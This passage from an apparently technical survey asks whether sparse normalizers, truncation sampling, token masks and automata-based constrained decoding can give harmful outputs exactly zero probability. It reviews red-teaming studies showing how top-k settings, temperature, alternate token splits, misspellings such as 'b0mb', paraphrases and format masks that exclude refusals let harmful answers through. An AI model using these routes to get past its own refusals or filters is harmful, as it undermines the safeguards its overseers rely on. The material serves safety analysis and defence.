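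A short list can also contain errors. For "draw", the model gave nonzero probability to only three answers, and the most probable one was wrong: "drawed" had 66.4 percent, "drawn" 32.2 percent and "draw" 1.4 percent.

Open-ended writing needs a much larger support. *Sparse Text Generation* used the entmax loss to fine-tune GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model with 345 million weights. α values of 1.2 and 1.3 worked best in its language modelling tests, much closer to softmax's α of 1. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the support contained an average of 2,532 of the 50,257 tokens, with a median of 1,210 and a range from 1 to 28,364. Five judges rated each of 100 story continuations on a scale from 1 to 5. Entmax scored 3.6 for how engaging the stories were, compared with 3.2 for the best method that cuts off softmax's tail at sampling time. The two tied on fluency.

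The same experiments suggest that a sparse normalizer works better when the model is also trained with it. On the Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 had an ε-perplexity of 13.23 with entmax in both training and output, about the same as 13.29 with softmax. When the model was trained with the standard loss and used entmax only for output, its ε-perplexity was 20.69.

### TS2: sparse training, dense output

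The most recent large experiment, *TS2* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026), uses sparsemax only during training. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B on about 61,000 example conversations, with the aim of keeping their answers varied. Fine-tuning with the standard loss pushes nearly all the probability onto the reference token, so a model gives much the same answer each time. The sparsemax loss stops pushing once the reference token's score leads the others by 1, so other good tokens stay close behind.

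Using sparsemax at the output would lose this benefit, because it gives the reference token all the probability once that token leads by 1. Xu and colleagues therefore switch to softmax when the model generates text. But softmax gives some probability to every token that training had excluded, and the total can be large. In the worst case, the reference token leads by exactly 1 and all the other tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000 have equal scores. Sparsemax then gives the reference token a probability of one, so the training loss is zero, while softmax gives the same token a probability of about 0.002 percent.

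To prevent this, they add a penalty to the sparsemax loss:

$$-\,w\,\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\notin S,\ i\neq r}\text{softmax}(z)_i\Big)$$

The sum is the softmax probability of all tokens outside the sparsemax support, except the reference token. The weight $w$ is 0.25 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen. In the running example, with the first or second token as the reference, softmax gives the two excluded tokens a combined probability of 18.6 percent, and the penalty before weighting is 0.21. The penalty shrinks the probability of excluded tokens but can't make it zero.

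Xu and colleagues tested the models on chat and programming tasks. For chat, they drew up to 32 answers to each question, used a scoring model to pick the best, and compared it with an answer from GPT-4. For programming, they counted the problems solved in at least one attempt. GEM is an earlier fine-tuning method that also aims for variety.

| Test | Standard loss | GEM | TS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
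| Llama, chat, best of 2 | 19.9% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama, chat, best of 32 | 29.8% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama, programming, 1 attempt | 24.6% | 31.9% | 32.8% |
| Llama, programming, 100 attempts | 72.6% | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen, chat, best of 2 | 18.4% | 18.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen, chat, best of 32 | 31.4% | 33.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen, programming, 1 attempt | 44.9% | 41.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen, programming, 100 attempts | 86.6% | 90.2% | 91.5% |

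TS2 helps most when there are many attempts to choose from, as expected from a method that produces more varied answers. With one or two attempts, the results are mixed. The variety doesn't help someone who wants a guarantee and may even be a drawback, since the return to softmax makes every text possible again. The only exact zeros in these tests came from an ordinary truncation rule that Xu and colleagues applied when sampling.

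Their results are less informative about how a current chatbot would perform with sparsemax at the output as well. In one comparison, they describe such a model as competitive on chat but less varied. In another, they report a chat score of 12.9 percent for sparsemax and 13.5 percent for 1.5-entmax, against 29.8 percent for the standard loss. The low scores probably come from models trained with a sparse loss that then generated text with softmax, without the extra penalty. Xu and colleagues found that this combination produces many irrelevant tokens. If so, the two results are compatible, and a sparse output layer does not necessarily make a chatbot much worse.

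Other recent work puts sparse normalizers inside the network. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) and *EntmaxKV* (2026) use entmax in the attention layers, where a zero means the model ignores some earlier part of the text. The models in *EntmaxKV* could find a password hidden in a long text, in some cases while reading less than 0.1 percent of the stored context. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses sparsemax and entmax to choose which parts of a network process each token. These zeros can make a model faster or more accurate on long texts, but they don't remove any token from the output distribution.

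### Implausible tokens and harmful tokens

A sparse output layer can give tokens a probability of exactly zero, but the training loss rewards matching the training data and has no term for harm. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* proves that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Suppose that one in 100 continuations of some passage in the training data begins with a token that leads to instructions for making a weapon. The ideal sparse model and the ideal softmax model both give that token a probability of 1 percent. Zero is ideal only for tokens that never follow the passage. Real models fall short of this ideal and also assign zero to some rare tokens that do occur, which makes perplexity infinite on text containing them.

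The threshold makes the mismatch worse because it is the same for all tokens. As Ji and colleagues note, the support of sparsemax always consists of the $k$ tokens with the highest logits, for some $k$. The same is true of entmax, so neither can exclude a harmful token and keep a harmless one with a lower logit. If the second token in the running example begins a harmful answer and the third begins a harmless one, sparsemax gives the second a probability of 30 percent and the third a probability of zero. A smaller support doesn't fix this, because shrinking the support removes the third and fourth tokens before the second.

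Zeros do work well against bad outputs that are also implausible. Translation models with softmax often give the empty text a higher probability than any translation that the search program finds. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) measured this on three translation tasks and found it for 7.5, 29.8 and 31.7 percent of sentences with softmax, but for at most 0.2 percent with 1.5-entmax. Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, had already concluded that entmax effectively solves the problem. Human translators hardly ever leave a sentence blank, so the model learns from its training data that an empty answer is implausible. Instructions for picking a lock or mixing an explosive are not implausible in this way, because people have written many of them in fluent, predictable prose.

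A sparse normalizer has its best chance of excluding harmful text when developers train the model on refusals, because this changes which responses are plausible. If the training examples answer a harmful request only with refusals, every other opening gets exactly zero probability once the logit of the refusal's first token exceeds all others by $1/(\alpha-1)$. Softmax would leave those openings some probability however long the training went on. The refusal must also keep a sufficient lead at every later step where a harmful continuation could branch off. The loss secures this lead only for the requests in the training data, and only to the extent that the model has learned them.

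The experiments described here don't show how often this works, because they measured translation quality, variety, coding success and human or automatic preference, not harmful output. The obvious test would be to repeat the experiment of Angell and colleagues, with its 10,000 answers to each harmful request, on a model with a sparse output layer. The well-known work on sparsemax and entmax doesn't include such a test.

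Some indirect evidence suggests that entmax would not exclude harmful answers. The harmful answers that Nazeri and colleagues found used only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. Entmax with α = 1.5 kept about 16 words per step in translation, and the milder setting for open-ended text kept thousands of tokens. The comparison is loose because a model trained with a sparse loss will have different logits. But if it ranks tokens similarly to the models Nazeri and colleagues tested, a support of this size will still contain the openings of harmful answers.

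## Cutting off unlikely tokens at sampling time

Most language models use softmax at the output, but many still have their tokens sampled from distributions with exact zeros. Before drawing each token, the program that runs the model drops the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This step, called truncation, needs no special training, and developers often publish recommended settings for it along with a model. It is also easy to undo, because the zeros depend on a few of the program's settings.

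### Five truncation rules

The common rules differ in how they decide where to cut:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most likely token and stops as soon as the tokens it has kept have a total probability of at least $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability.
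- η-sampling keeps every token with a probability above $\min(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-h})$, where $h$ is the entropy of the distribution and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant.
- p-less sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least $\sum_v p(v)^2$, the sum of the squares of all the probabilities.

η-sampling comes from Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, who suggest an ε of about 0.0009. The cut-off then stays at 0.0009 until the distribution is as spread out as 33 equally likely tokens, and falls from there. This matters after a word like "The", which thousands of different words can follow. A fixed cut-off would remove most of them.

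*p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) proposes a cutoff with no setting to choose. The cutoff is the sum of the squared token probabilities, which is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. This sum is also a weighted average of the token probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and at least one token is always kept.

The rules give quite different results for the four-token example from the previous section, with logits 2.0, 1.6, 0.9 and −1.0:

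| Token | Softmax | Top-k = 2 | Top-p = 0.9 | Min-p = 0.1 | η-sampling | p-less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.487 | 0.599 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.487 | 1 |
| Second | 0.327 | 0.401 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.327 | 0 |
| Third | 0.162 | 0 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 | 0 |

The first two tokens total 0.814, short of top-p's threshold of 0.9, so top-p also keeps the third. Min-p sets its cut-off at a tenth of the top token's probability of 0.487, which removes only the fourth token. The p-less cut-off is 0.371, which leaves a single token. η-sampling has a far lower cut-off and removes nothing.

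Min-p works much like a sparse normalizer. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so at temperature 1, min-p with a fraction of 0.1 drops every token whose logit is more than 2.3 below the highest. Sparsemax drops every token whose logit is at least 1 below the highest, and sometimes others too. Like sparsemax, all five rules drop the least likely tokens first, so they can't drop a harmful token and keep a less likely harmless one.

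### Where the removed probability goes

After dropping tokens, the program divides the probability of each survivor by the total that is left. If $A$ is the set of tokens that the rule keeps, then

$$p_A(v)=\frac{p(v)}{Z}\ \text{ for } v\in A,\qquad p_A(v)=0\ \text{ otherwise},\qquad Z=\sum_{u\in A}p(u)$$

The probability of every kept token is multiplied by the same factor, $1/Z$, whether the token leads to a refusal or to a harmful answer. If the second token in the example begins a harmful answer, top-k = 2 raises its probability from 0.327 to 0.401. If the third token does, top-k = 2 removes it, but top-p and min-p raise its probability slightly, from 0.162 to 0.166.

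Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps tokens that hold at least 90 percent of the probability, so each surviving token's probability grows by a factor of at most 1.11. Over a 200-token answer, these factors can multiply to as much as 1.4 billion. One exact wording with a probability of $10^{-200}$ would still be negligibly likely, but the total probability of all harmful wordings can rise or fall. At a single step, truncation lowers the risk if harmful text is more common after the tokens it drops than after those it keeps, and raises it if harmful text is less common after the dropped tokens.

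### Why cutting off the tail improves text

People introduced truncation to improve the quality of text, and the theory behind it is about quality too. Hewitt and colleagues treat a model's distribution as a mixture of two others:

$$p(v)=\lambda\,p^*(v)+(1-\lambda)\,q(v)$$

Here $p^*$ is the true distribution of the next token, $q$ is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. The second part is there because training can't identify exactly which tokens are impossible, and the standard training loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a token that then occurs. The model therefore does best by giving every token a little probability.

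Language models hedge by giving some probability to unlikely words, and sampling one of those words can ruin the rest of a text. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting how often the words occurred together. They mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution. Once a word was drawn from the uniform part, the model had to predict from a combination of words that was not in its training data, and the rest of the text was nonsense.

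In this view, truncation removes the probability that $q$ gives to tokens that are impossible under $p^*$. Such a token gets its probability only from $q$, so it can't have much. If λ = 0.8 and $q$ is exactly uniform over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its probability is about four in a million. A cut-off just above that removes all the impossible tokens and few of the possible ones.

Hewitt and colleagues criticize top-p for cutting far more than this. After "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p = 0.95 drops every other continuation, although many people are called Donald. This is a flaw in a writing tool, but it can help with safety. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.96, the same cutoff removes every other first word.

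### What a cut-off can prove

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove a similar result without assuming a mixture. Suppose that the model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than a factor of $e^{-\delta}$, so that $p(v)\ge e^{-\delta}p^*(v)$ for every token. Now take a token that is truly impossible. The other tokens have a total true probability of 1, so the model gives them at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total. This leaves at most

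$$1-e^{-\delta}$$

for the impossible token. If the program keeps only tokens with a probability above this value, every token it can draw is possible under the true distribution.

The condition is hard to meet. If the model may underestimate a token's probability by up to 10 percent, the cut-off has to be 0.1, which removes only the fourth token in the example. If it may underestimate by up to half, the cut-off has to be 0.5, which removes all four. A cut-off of 0.0009 is certain to work only if the model underestimates no token by more than about 0.09 percent of its true probability, and real models are unlikely to be that accurate after every text. The theorem therefore explains why truncation tends to help, but it doesn't certify individual tokens at the usual settings.

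Finlayson and colleagues also describe a rule that can drop a token while keeping a less likely one. A model's output layer can produce only a limited range of distributions, so a well-trained model can give the same output for several different true distributions. The rule keeps a token only if it is possible under every true distribution that fits the output and the assumed limit on errors. In a toy example with probabilities 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, it drops the first token and keeps the third, which no single probability cut-off could do.

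Neither result guarantees safety, because both concern which text is possible under the true distribution, and that includes harmful text. Finlayson and colleagues suggest the text of the internet as a stand-in for the true distribution, and people have posted plenty of scams, threats and instructions for weapons there. Perfect truncation of a perfect model would remove gibberish but leave the model able to produce all of these.

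As with sparse normalizers, the argument looks better for a model trained on refusals, because the distribution it is meant to learn gives the first token of a harmful answer zero probability. A high enough cut-off then removes that token, provided the limit on the model's errors holds after every prompt, including prompts an attacker has designed to cause errors. Ordinary training does not establish such a limit.

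### Top-p and top-k when a model refuses

Top-p and top-k behave differently when a model is confident. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.95. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only that token and gives every other token a probability of exactly zero. Top-k with k = 5 also keeps four other tokens, however unlikely they are.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, compared sampling settings by searching for harmful answers to 128 harmful requests, for up to ten minutes per request. They counted an answer only if it was at least about one ten-thousandth as probable as a typical answer of the same length. With the default settings of Llama 3.1 8B (temperature 0.6 and top-p = 0.9), they found a harmful answer to 24 percent of the requests. With top-k, they found one for more than 90 percent, whether $k$ was 5, 10 or 20. For 30 of the requests,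 they found none at the default settings but found one under every alternative setting. They suspect that safety training has been fitted too closely to the defaults.

If the search runs out of answers to check before it runs out of time, it proves that the judge would not call any answer above the probability limit harmful. This proof of safety is limited. It does not establish the prompt claim, because less likely answers could still be harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reported percentages imply that the search found a harmful answer to 31 of the 128 requests, ran out of time on 89 and ran out of answers to check on only 8. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ran out of answers to check on 58.

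Training can matter more than the truncation rule. Lin and colleagues also tested a model given latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep refusing when someone disturbs its internal activations. The search found no harmful answers at the default settings, and with top-k = 5 it found them for only 2.3 percent of the requests.

Part of the danger of top-k comes from the first token. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) selects prompts for which one opening token led to no harmful answers in up to 100 attempts, then compares up to 100 possible opening tokens for each prompt. At least one of these tokens led to harmful answers at least half the time for 34 of 64 such prompts with Gemma 3, 64 of 94 with Gemma 4, and 30 of 87 with Qwen 3.8.

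The same paper simulates a way to make truncation depend on harm. The method estimates how often each opening token leads to a harmful answer, multiplies that rate by 32 and subtracts the result from the token's log-probability before applying top-p. If a token leads to harm half the time, its log-probability falls by 16, which divides its probability by about nine million. In the running example, applying this to the second token would remove it from the support under top-p = 0.9 and keep the less likely third token. However, the method needs a reliable estimate of the harm rate for every opening token after every prompt, and the simulation changes only the first token of an answer.

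### Temperature and random seeds

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so top-p has to keep more tokens to reach the same total. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects refusals in seven open-weight models, using 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks, about half of which a model should refuse. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, the researchers drew ten answers at temperature 2 with truncation switched on. On average, 91.9 percent of these answers were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the refused prompts got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

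With p-less sampling, refusals fell most at the highest temperature. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful and harmless requests, Llama 3.1 8B kept 99.7 percent of its refusals at temperature 1, 98.6 percent at 1.5 and 92.0 percent at 2. With the model's default of top-p = 0.9, nearly all of its text at temperature 2 was gibberish.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, switched truncation off and looked at lower temperatures. Four models answered 876 harmful requests five times at each temperature, with a different random seed (the number that starts the random draws) each time. A judge model sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. The table gives the share of requests for which the five answers did not all fall into the same category:

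| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Across all temperatures and seeds, 18 to 28 percent of requests changed category, depending on the model. Many of these changes were mild. If partial answers count as refusals, the average falls from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group for Llama, and requests about self-harm were the most stable.

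It is less clear that a higher temperature makes the average answer more harmful. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0 percent, at temperature 1. But in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), the rate of harmful answers rose with temperature for most models, though by very different amounts. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues also saw an increase in two small DeepSeek-R1 models that they had trained to refuse. The increase was steep above temperature 0.8 on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. Looser top-p and top-k settings had a milder effect.

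Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that sampling settings can matter a great deal even when the average rate of harmful answers hardly changes. They gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of settings, and drew 49 answers to each request under each combination. The average rate stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose with the temperature, with $k$ and with $p$.

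Both can be true because looser settings spread the risk over more requests. If a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, its average rate is 20 percent, and repeating the requests doesn't change which ones succeed. If it instead complies with every request one time in five, the average is the same, but with 49 attempts at each, all 100 requests will almost certainly succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from a practically zero probability of success to a small positive one, which matters more for a guarantee.

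Such results depend heavily on how a study judges success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 answers to each of 50 requests. Every request got at least one answer without the usual refusal phrases, which some studies count as a success for the attacker. When people read the answers, they found a real success for only about 42 percent of the requests. That is still far higher than the rate found with single answers, and the paper concludes that safety training may provide "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion".

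### Checking for a refusal first

Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding to keep refusals intact at high temperatures. The program first writes an answer greedily and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. If the answer matches an opening, the program completes and returns it. As soon as the answer no longer matches any opening on the list, the program discards it and samples a new one at the chosen temperature.

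At temperature 2, this raised the share of refusals that survived from 91.9 to 98.3 percent. The share of refused prompts that got at least one other coherent answer in ten fell to between 1.5 and 11.9 percent, depending on the model. The check added only 2 to 4 percent to the typical response time for prompts that the model did not refuse, because most answers stop matching the list within a few tokens.

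When the check recognizes a refusal, only one answer to that prompt remains possible. If this answer is harmless, the probability of harm is exactly zero, and the prompt claim holds. But the check misses refusals with unusual wording. For Qwen2.5 7B, it missed a fifth of them, though most of the sampled answers that followed were refusals anyway. The check also does nothing when the greedy answer is harmful. When the greedy answer is harmless but not a refusal, the program samples as usual, and 0.7 to 1.4 percent of those samples were harmful at temperature 2. Howard and colleagues describe the protection as "empirical rather than a formal guarantee".

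### How a zero can fail in software

Truncation gives a token zero probability only while the sampling settings stay the same. Howard and colleagues list the defaults for the models they used: top-p = 0.8 with top-k = 20 for Qwen2.5, top-p = 0.95 with top-k = 64 for Gemma 4, and top-p = 0.9 alone for Llama 3.1. Anyone who runs these models can choose other values or switch truncation off, as Larsen did. Some online services also let customers set the temperature and top-p.

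The same settings can set different tokens to zero, depending on the order in which a program applies them. Take the four-token example with temperature 2 and min-p = 0.1. If the program applies the temperature first, the tokens have probabilities of 0.382, 0.313, 0.220 and 0.085. The cut-off is 0.038, so the program keeps all four. If the program truncates first, it removes the fourth token at temperature 1, and no later change of temperature can restore it. Top-k avoids this because the temperature doesn't change the ranking. Tan and colleagues compute the p-less cut-off after applying the temperature, and at temperature 2 it keeps the second token, which it removes at temperature 1.

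Combining two rules creates a similar problem. With top-k = 3 and top-p = 0.82, a program that applies top-k first and rescales gives the first two tokens a total probability of 0.834. That meets the top-p threshold, so the program removes the third token. If a program instead applies top-p to the original probabilities, the first two tokens total only 0.814, so it keeps the third. A guarantee therefore has to specify the order of the steps as well as the top-k and top-p values.

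Rounding can create unintended zeros. In half precision, a 16-bit number format, the smallest positive number is about $6\times10^{-8}$, so a probability of $10^{-8}$ is rounded to zero, though it would stay positive in a 32-bit format.

An error in the drawing step can also return a token whose probability is exactly zero. Some programs draw a random number between 0 and 1 and add up the token probabilities until the running total reaches it. If the random number is exactly 0 and the program accepts a total equal to it, the program returns the first token in the list, even if truncation has dropped that token. Rounding may also leave the final total slightly below 1. If the random number is above that total, some programs return the last token in the list by default, even if it has been dropped. It is safer to set the logits of dropped tokens to minus infinity, add random noise to all the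 logits and pick the token with the highest result. Minus infinity plus any finite number is still minus infinity, so a dropped token can't be picked while any other token remains.

Even when the code is correct, the tokens that get zero probability can change from one run to the next. Greedy decoding should always give the same answer to a prompt, but in Larsen's tests at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to only 73.4 percent of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6 percent. The likely cause is rounding on the graphics processors, which can differ between runs when they process many requests together. If two tokens have almost the same logit, a tiny difference decides which one ranks first, so a token with zero probability in one run can be the only possible token in the next. Under other truncation rules, tokens close to the cut-off can move in or out of the support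 in the same way.

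## From a forbidden token to a forbidden text

Sparse normalizers and truncation rules always remove the least likely tokens first. A hard mask removes whichever tokens the developer chooses, so it can exclude a high-probability token that is harmful and keep a low-probability token that is harmless. It is difficult to choose masks that block a whole text, and to do this for every text that counts as harmful.

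### Cutting every path

A model produces a sequence of tokens, and a program joins them into text. Several sequences can give the same text. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "the" is one token, but t followed by he, or th followed by e, spells the same word. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, therefore define the probability of a text $s$ as a sum over all the token sequences that spell it:

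$$P(s\mid x)=\sum_{y\ \text{spells}\ s} P(y\mid x)$$

A token sequence has probability zero if any of its tokens does. A text's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that spell it, so the text is impossible only if every one of those sequences contains a zero-probability token. To exclude all harmful texts, a developer must block every sequence that spells any of them, though blocking one token can rule out many sequences.

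The forbidden token must also come early enough to keep the text from becoming harmful. Forbidding the end-of-text token right after a harmful sentence makes that exact answer impossible, but the model then keeps writing, and every continuation is still harmful.

The number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with its length (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). Vieira and colleagues found hundreds for "Hello, world". Training uses only the tokenizer's own split, called the canonical one, and models usually give the others little probability, though under softmax it is never zero.

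Vieira and colleagues remove the other splits with a mask. With the merging method that most tokenizers use, every beginning of a canonical sequence is itself canonical, so the program can check one token at a time. After "th", for example, it excludes "e", because the tokenizer would have encoded "the" as one token. Each text then has a single path, so one cut removes the text. They also prove that conditioning a model on canonical sequences can only bring it closer to the true distribution of tokens, so this step does not reduce the model's quality.

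### What a word ban leaves open

Suppose someone asks a toy model to write a hoax call to a school. The answer begins "There is a", and the model can continue in five ways. The table gives the probability of each continuation with no ban, with a ban on the single token "bomb", and with a ban on the word "bomb" however the model splits it into tokens. Under either ban, the program rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

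| Continuation | No ban | Token banned | Word banned in every split |
|---|---|---|---|
| bomb, as one token | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| bomb, as bo and mb | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |
| b0mb, with a zero | 0.03 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| device that will explode | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.395 |
| cake sale | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.526 |
| Total for the four threats | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.474 |

The token ban doesn't remove the word, and it makes the rare split two and a half times as likely as before. Banning the word in every split removes it, but nearly half of the answers are still threats, mostly the paraphrase.

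The ban also blocks harmless answers, such as "There is a bomb disposal team on the way" or "There is a bombastic speech in act two". Adding "device" to the list would block the paraphrase, but it would also block most sentences about electronics and still miss "something in the basement that goes off at noon".

Real software has the same gaps. The *logits process* code in vLLM, a program for running language models, converts each banned word into tokens with and without a space in front, because the tokenizer treats the two differently. It uses only the tokenizer's own split each time, so the list contains at most two token sequences per word, and a model can still write "bomb" as "bo" followed by "mb".

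Listing whole harmful answers works no better. The tree search by Nazeri and colleagues produces such a list, with the exact probability of each answer, and they suggest using the list to train the model further. In the Wi-Fi case described earlier, the listed answers accounted for almost none of the probability of harm, so masking only those answers would barely reduce the risk.

### Masks that follow a pattern

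Exact guarantees are possible for anything that a program can recognize letter by letter. The simplest such program is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each character. Four states are enough to keep "bomb" out of a text. They record whether the text so far ends in "b", "bo", "bom", or none of these. The word can appear only if the automaton is in the "bom" state and the next letter is "b".

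A model writes tokens rather than letters, so the program runs the automaton through all the letters of each token in advance. If a token would complete the word at any point, the mask removes it. For a vocabulary of six tokens, this gives the following table, where each entry is the next state:

| Text ends in | bomb | bo | mb | m | b | at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of these | removed | bo | b | none | b | none |
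| b | removed | bo | b | none | b | none |
| bo | removed | bo | removed | bom | b | none |
| bom | removed | removed | b | none | removed | none |

At the start, the mask removes only the token bomb. If the model draws bo, the mask removes bomb and mb, but the token at remains available, so the model can still write "boat". If the model draws m instead of at, the text ends in bom, and the mask removes bomb, bo and b. The token b is available everywhere else. This vocabulary can spell "bomb" in three ways, and the mask blocks one at the first token, one at the second and one at the third.

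Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, automate this for any pattern that a finite automaton can describe. They combine an automaton for the pattern with a transducer that turns tokens into letters. The transducer depends only on the vocabulary, so the program can compute it once for each model. At each step, the combined automaton lists the tokens that can come next, the program sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, and the drawn token moves the automaton to its next state. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) uses the same loop for grammars.

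A finite automaton can't check that brackets nested to arbitrary depth match, because it can count only up to a fixed limit. Koo and colleagues therefore use a pushdown automaton, which also has a stack. It adds a symbol to the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. Their method covers the syntax of most programming languages. It rejects any grammar that would sometimes give the automaton more than one possible next move, and the grammar's author then has to rewrite it.

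The table for "bomb" depends only on the answer, so its zeros apply whatever the prompt or the logits, and so it meets the all-prompts claim for texts that contain this word. This holds only if the program applies the mask after every other step that changes the logits and nobody removes it.

It is harder to guarantee that an answer completes a pattern than that it avoids a word. A text without "bomb" is acceptable wherever it stops, but a text in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, is invalid until its last bracket, and a length limit can cut it off before then. The vocabulary can also lack tokens that the pattern needs. Koo and colleagues give the example of a pattern for hexadecimal numbers, which use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, and a vocabulary that has only the digits. The model then can't write numbers with letters, and with a stricter pattern it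 might reach a point where no token is allowed and have to stop without an answer.

### Models that write several tokens at once

Masks of this kind rely on the model writing from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once and draw each one independently, so tokens that are acceptable separately can form a forbidden text. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop may come in either position, but ".." is not a number. If each position is a 1 or a full stop with equal probability, the model writes ".." a quarter of the time. A separate mask for each position can prevent this only by also forbidding one of the valid numbers.

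Their algorithm treats the positions jointly. It works backwards from the last position and computes, for each state of the automaton, the total probability of all valid completions from there. It then draws the tokens using these totals as weights. In the example, "1.", ".1" and "11" each get a probability of one third, and ".." gets exactly zero. Another version repeatedly splits the text in half and processes the pieces in parallel, so the number of sequential steps grows with the logarithm of the length.

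Dang and Ermon tested the method on BFCL-Live, which measures whether a model writes correct commands for other software. The method raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, an open-weight diffusion model, from 63.9 to 71.5 percent with greedy decoding and from 22.3 to 69.0 percent with random sampling. It added less than 5 percent to the running time. Earlier methods for grammars draw tokens and check them afterwards, so they may run out of attempts before they find a valid text.

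### When a mask removes the refusal

Several earlier studies found that strict formats make models reason worse. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) attribute most of this effect to differences in the prompts and formats compared, and little to the masks. They used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. In one test, a model had to join the last letters of several names, and a second model extracted the answer from its reasoning. With the same prompt and reasoning, a mask on the extracted answer raised accuracy for all six models compared, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. The largest gain from masking invalid answers in any of their tests was 17.4 percent.

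They attribute the gain to the rescaling after each masked step, which never makes an allowed answer less likely. This helps when the answer is correct, but the rescaling also never makes a harmful answer less likely if the mask allows it.

The effect is largest when the mask happens to exclude refusals. Take the model from the earlier example, which refuses a harmful request 9,999 times out of 10,000 and otherwise gives a harmful answer half the time. Its residual mass is one in 20,000. Now suppose that the required format is a numbered list of instructions, and that the mask removes every refusal at the first token. With $r$ for the probability of a refusal, the new probability of harm is

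$$\frac{P(H\mid x)}{1-r}=\frac{0.00005}{0.0001}=0.5$$

The risk has grown 10,000 times even though the format contains nothing harmful and the mask works perfectly. The more reliably a model refuses, the larger this factor becomes. Some of the harm may disappear if the model refuses later, for instance inside an open text field. A safer design includes a refusal among the allowed answers.

Drawing complete answers and discarding the invalid ones doesn't help either. Vieira and colleagues note that this method takes $1/Z$ attempts on average to get one valid answer, where $Z$ is the total probability of the valid answers. Here that means about 10,000 attempts per accepted answer, and half of the accepted answers are still harmful.

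### A judge in place of a pattern

No automaton recognizes harm in the ordinary sense of the word, so developers use a trained classifier as the judge. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang et al., 2026) studies judges that read the user's request before the model answers. Usually, the system returns a fixed refusal whenever the judge flags a request. In the paper's design, the judge writes a short warning, the system puts it before the request, and the model can then answer or refuse.

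They prove that both designs are equally safe if the program also forces the refusal on flagged requests. The proof takes only two cases. On a flagged request, both systems return the refusal with probability one. On any other request, both leave the model alone. For the system as a whole, this means

$$P_{\text{system}}(H\mid x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the judge flags } x\\ P(H\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

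The zero is exact, but it covers only what the judge flags. Huang and colleagues tested four existing judges on 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless requests:
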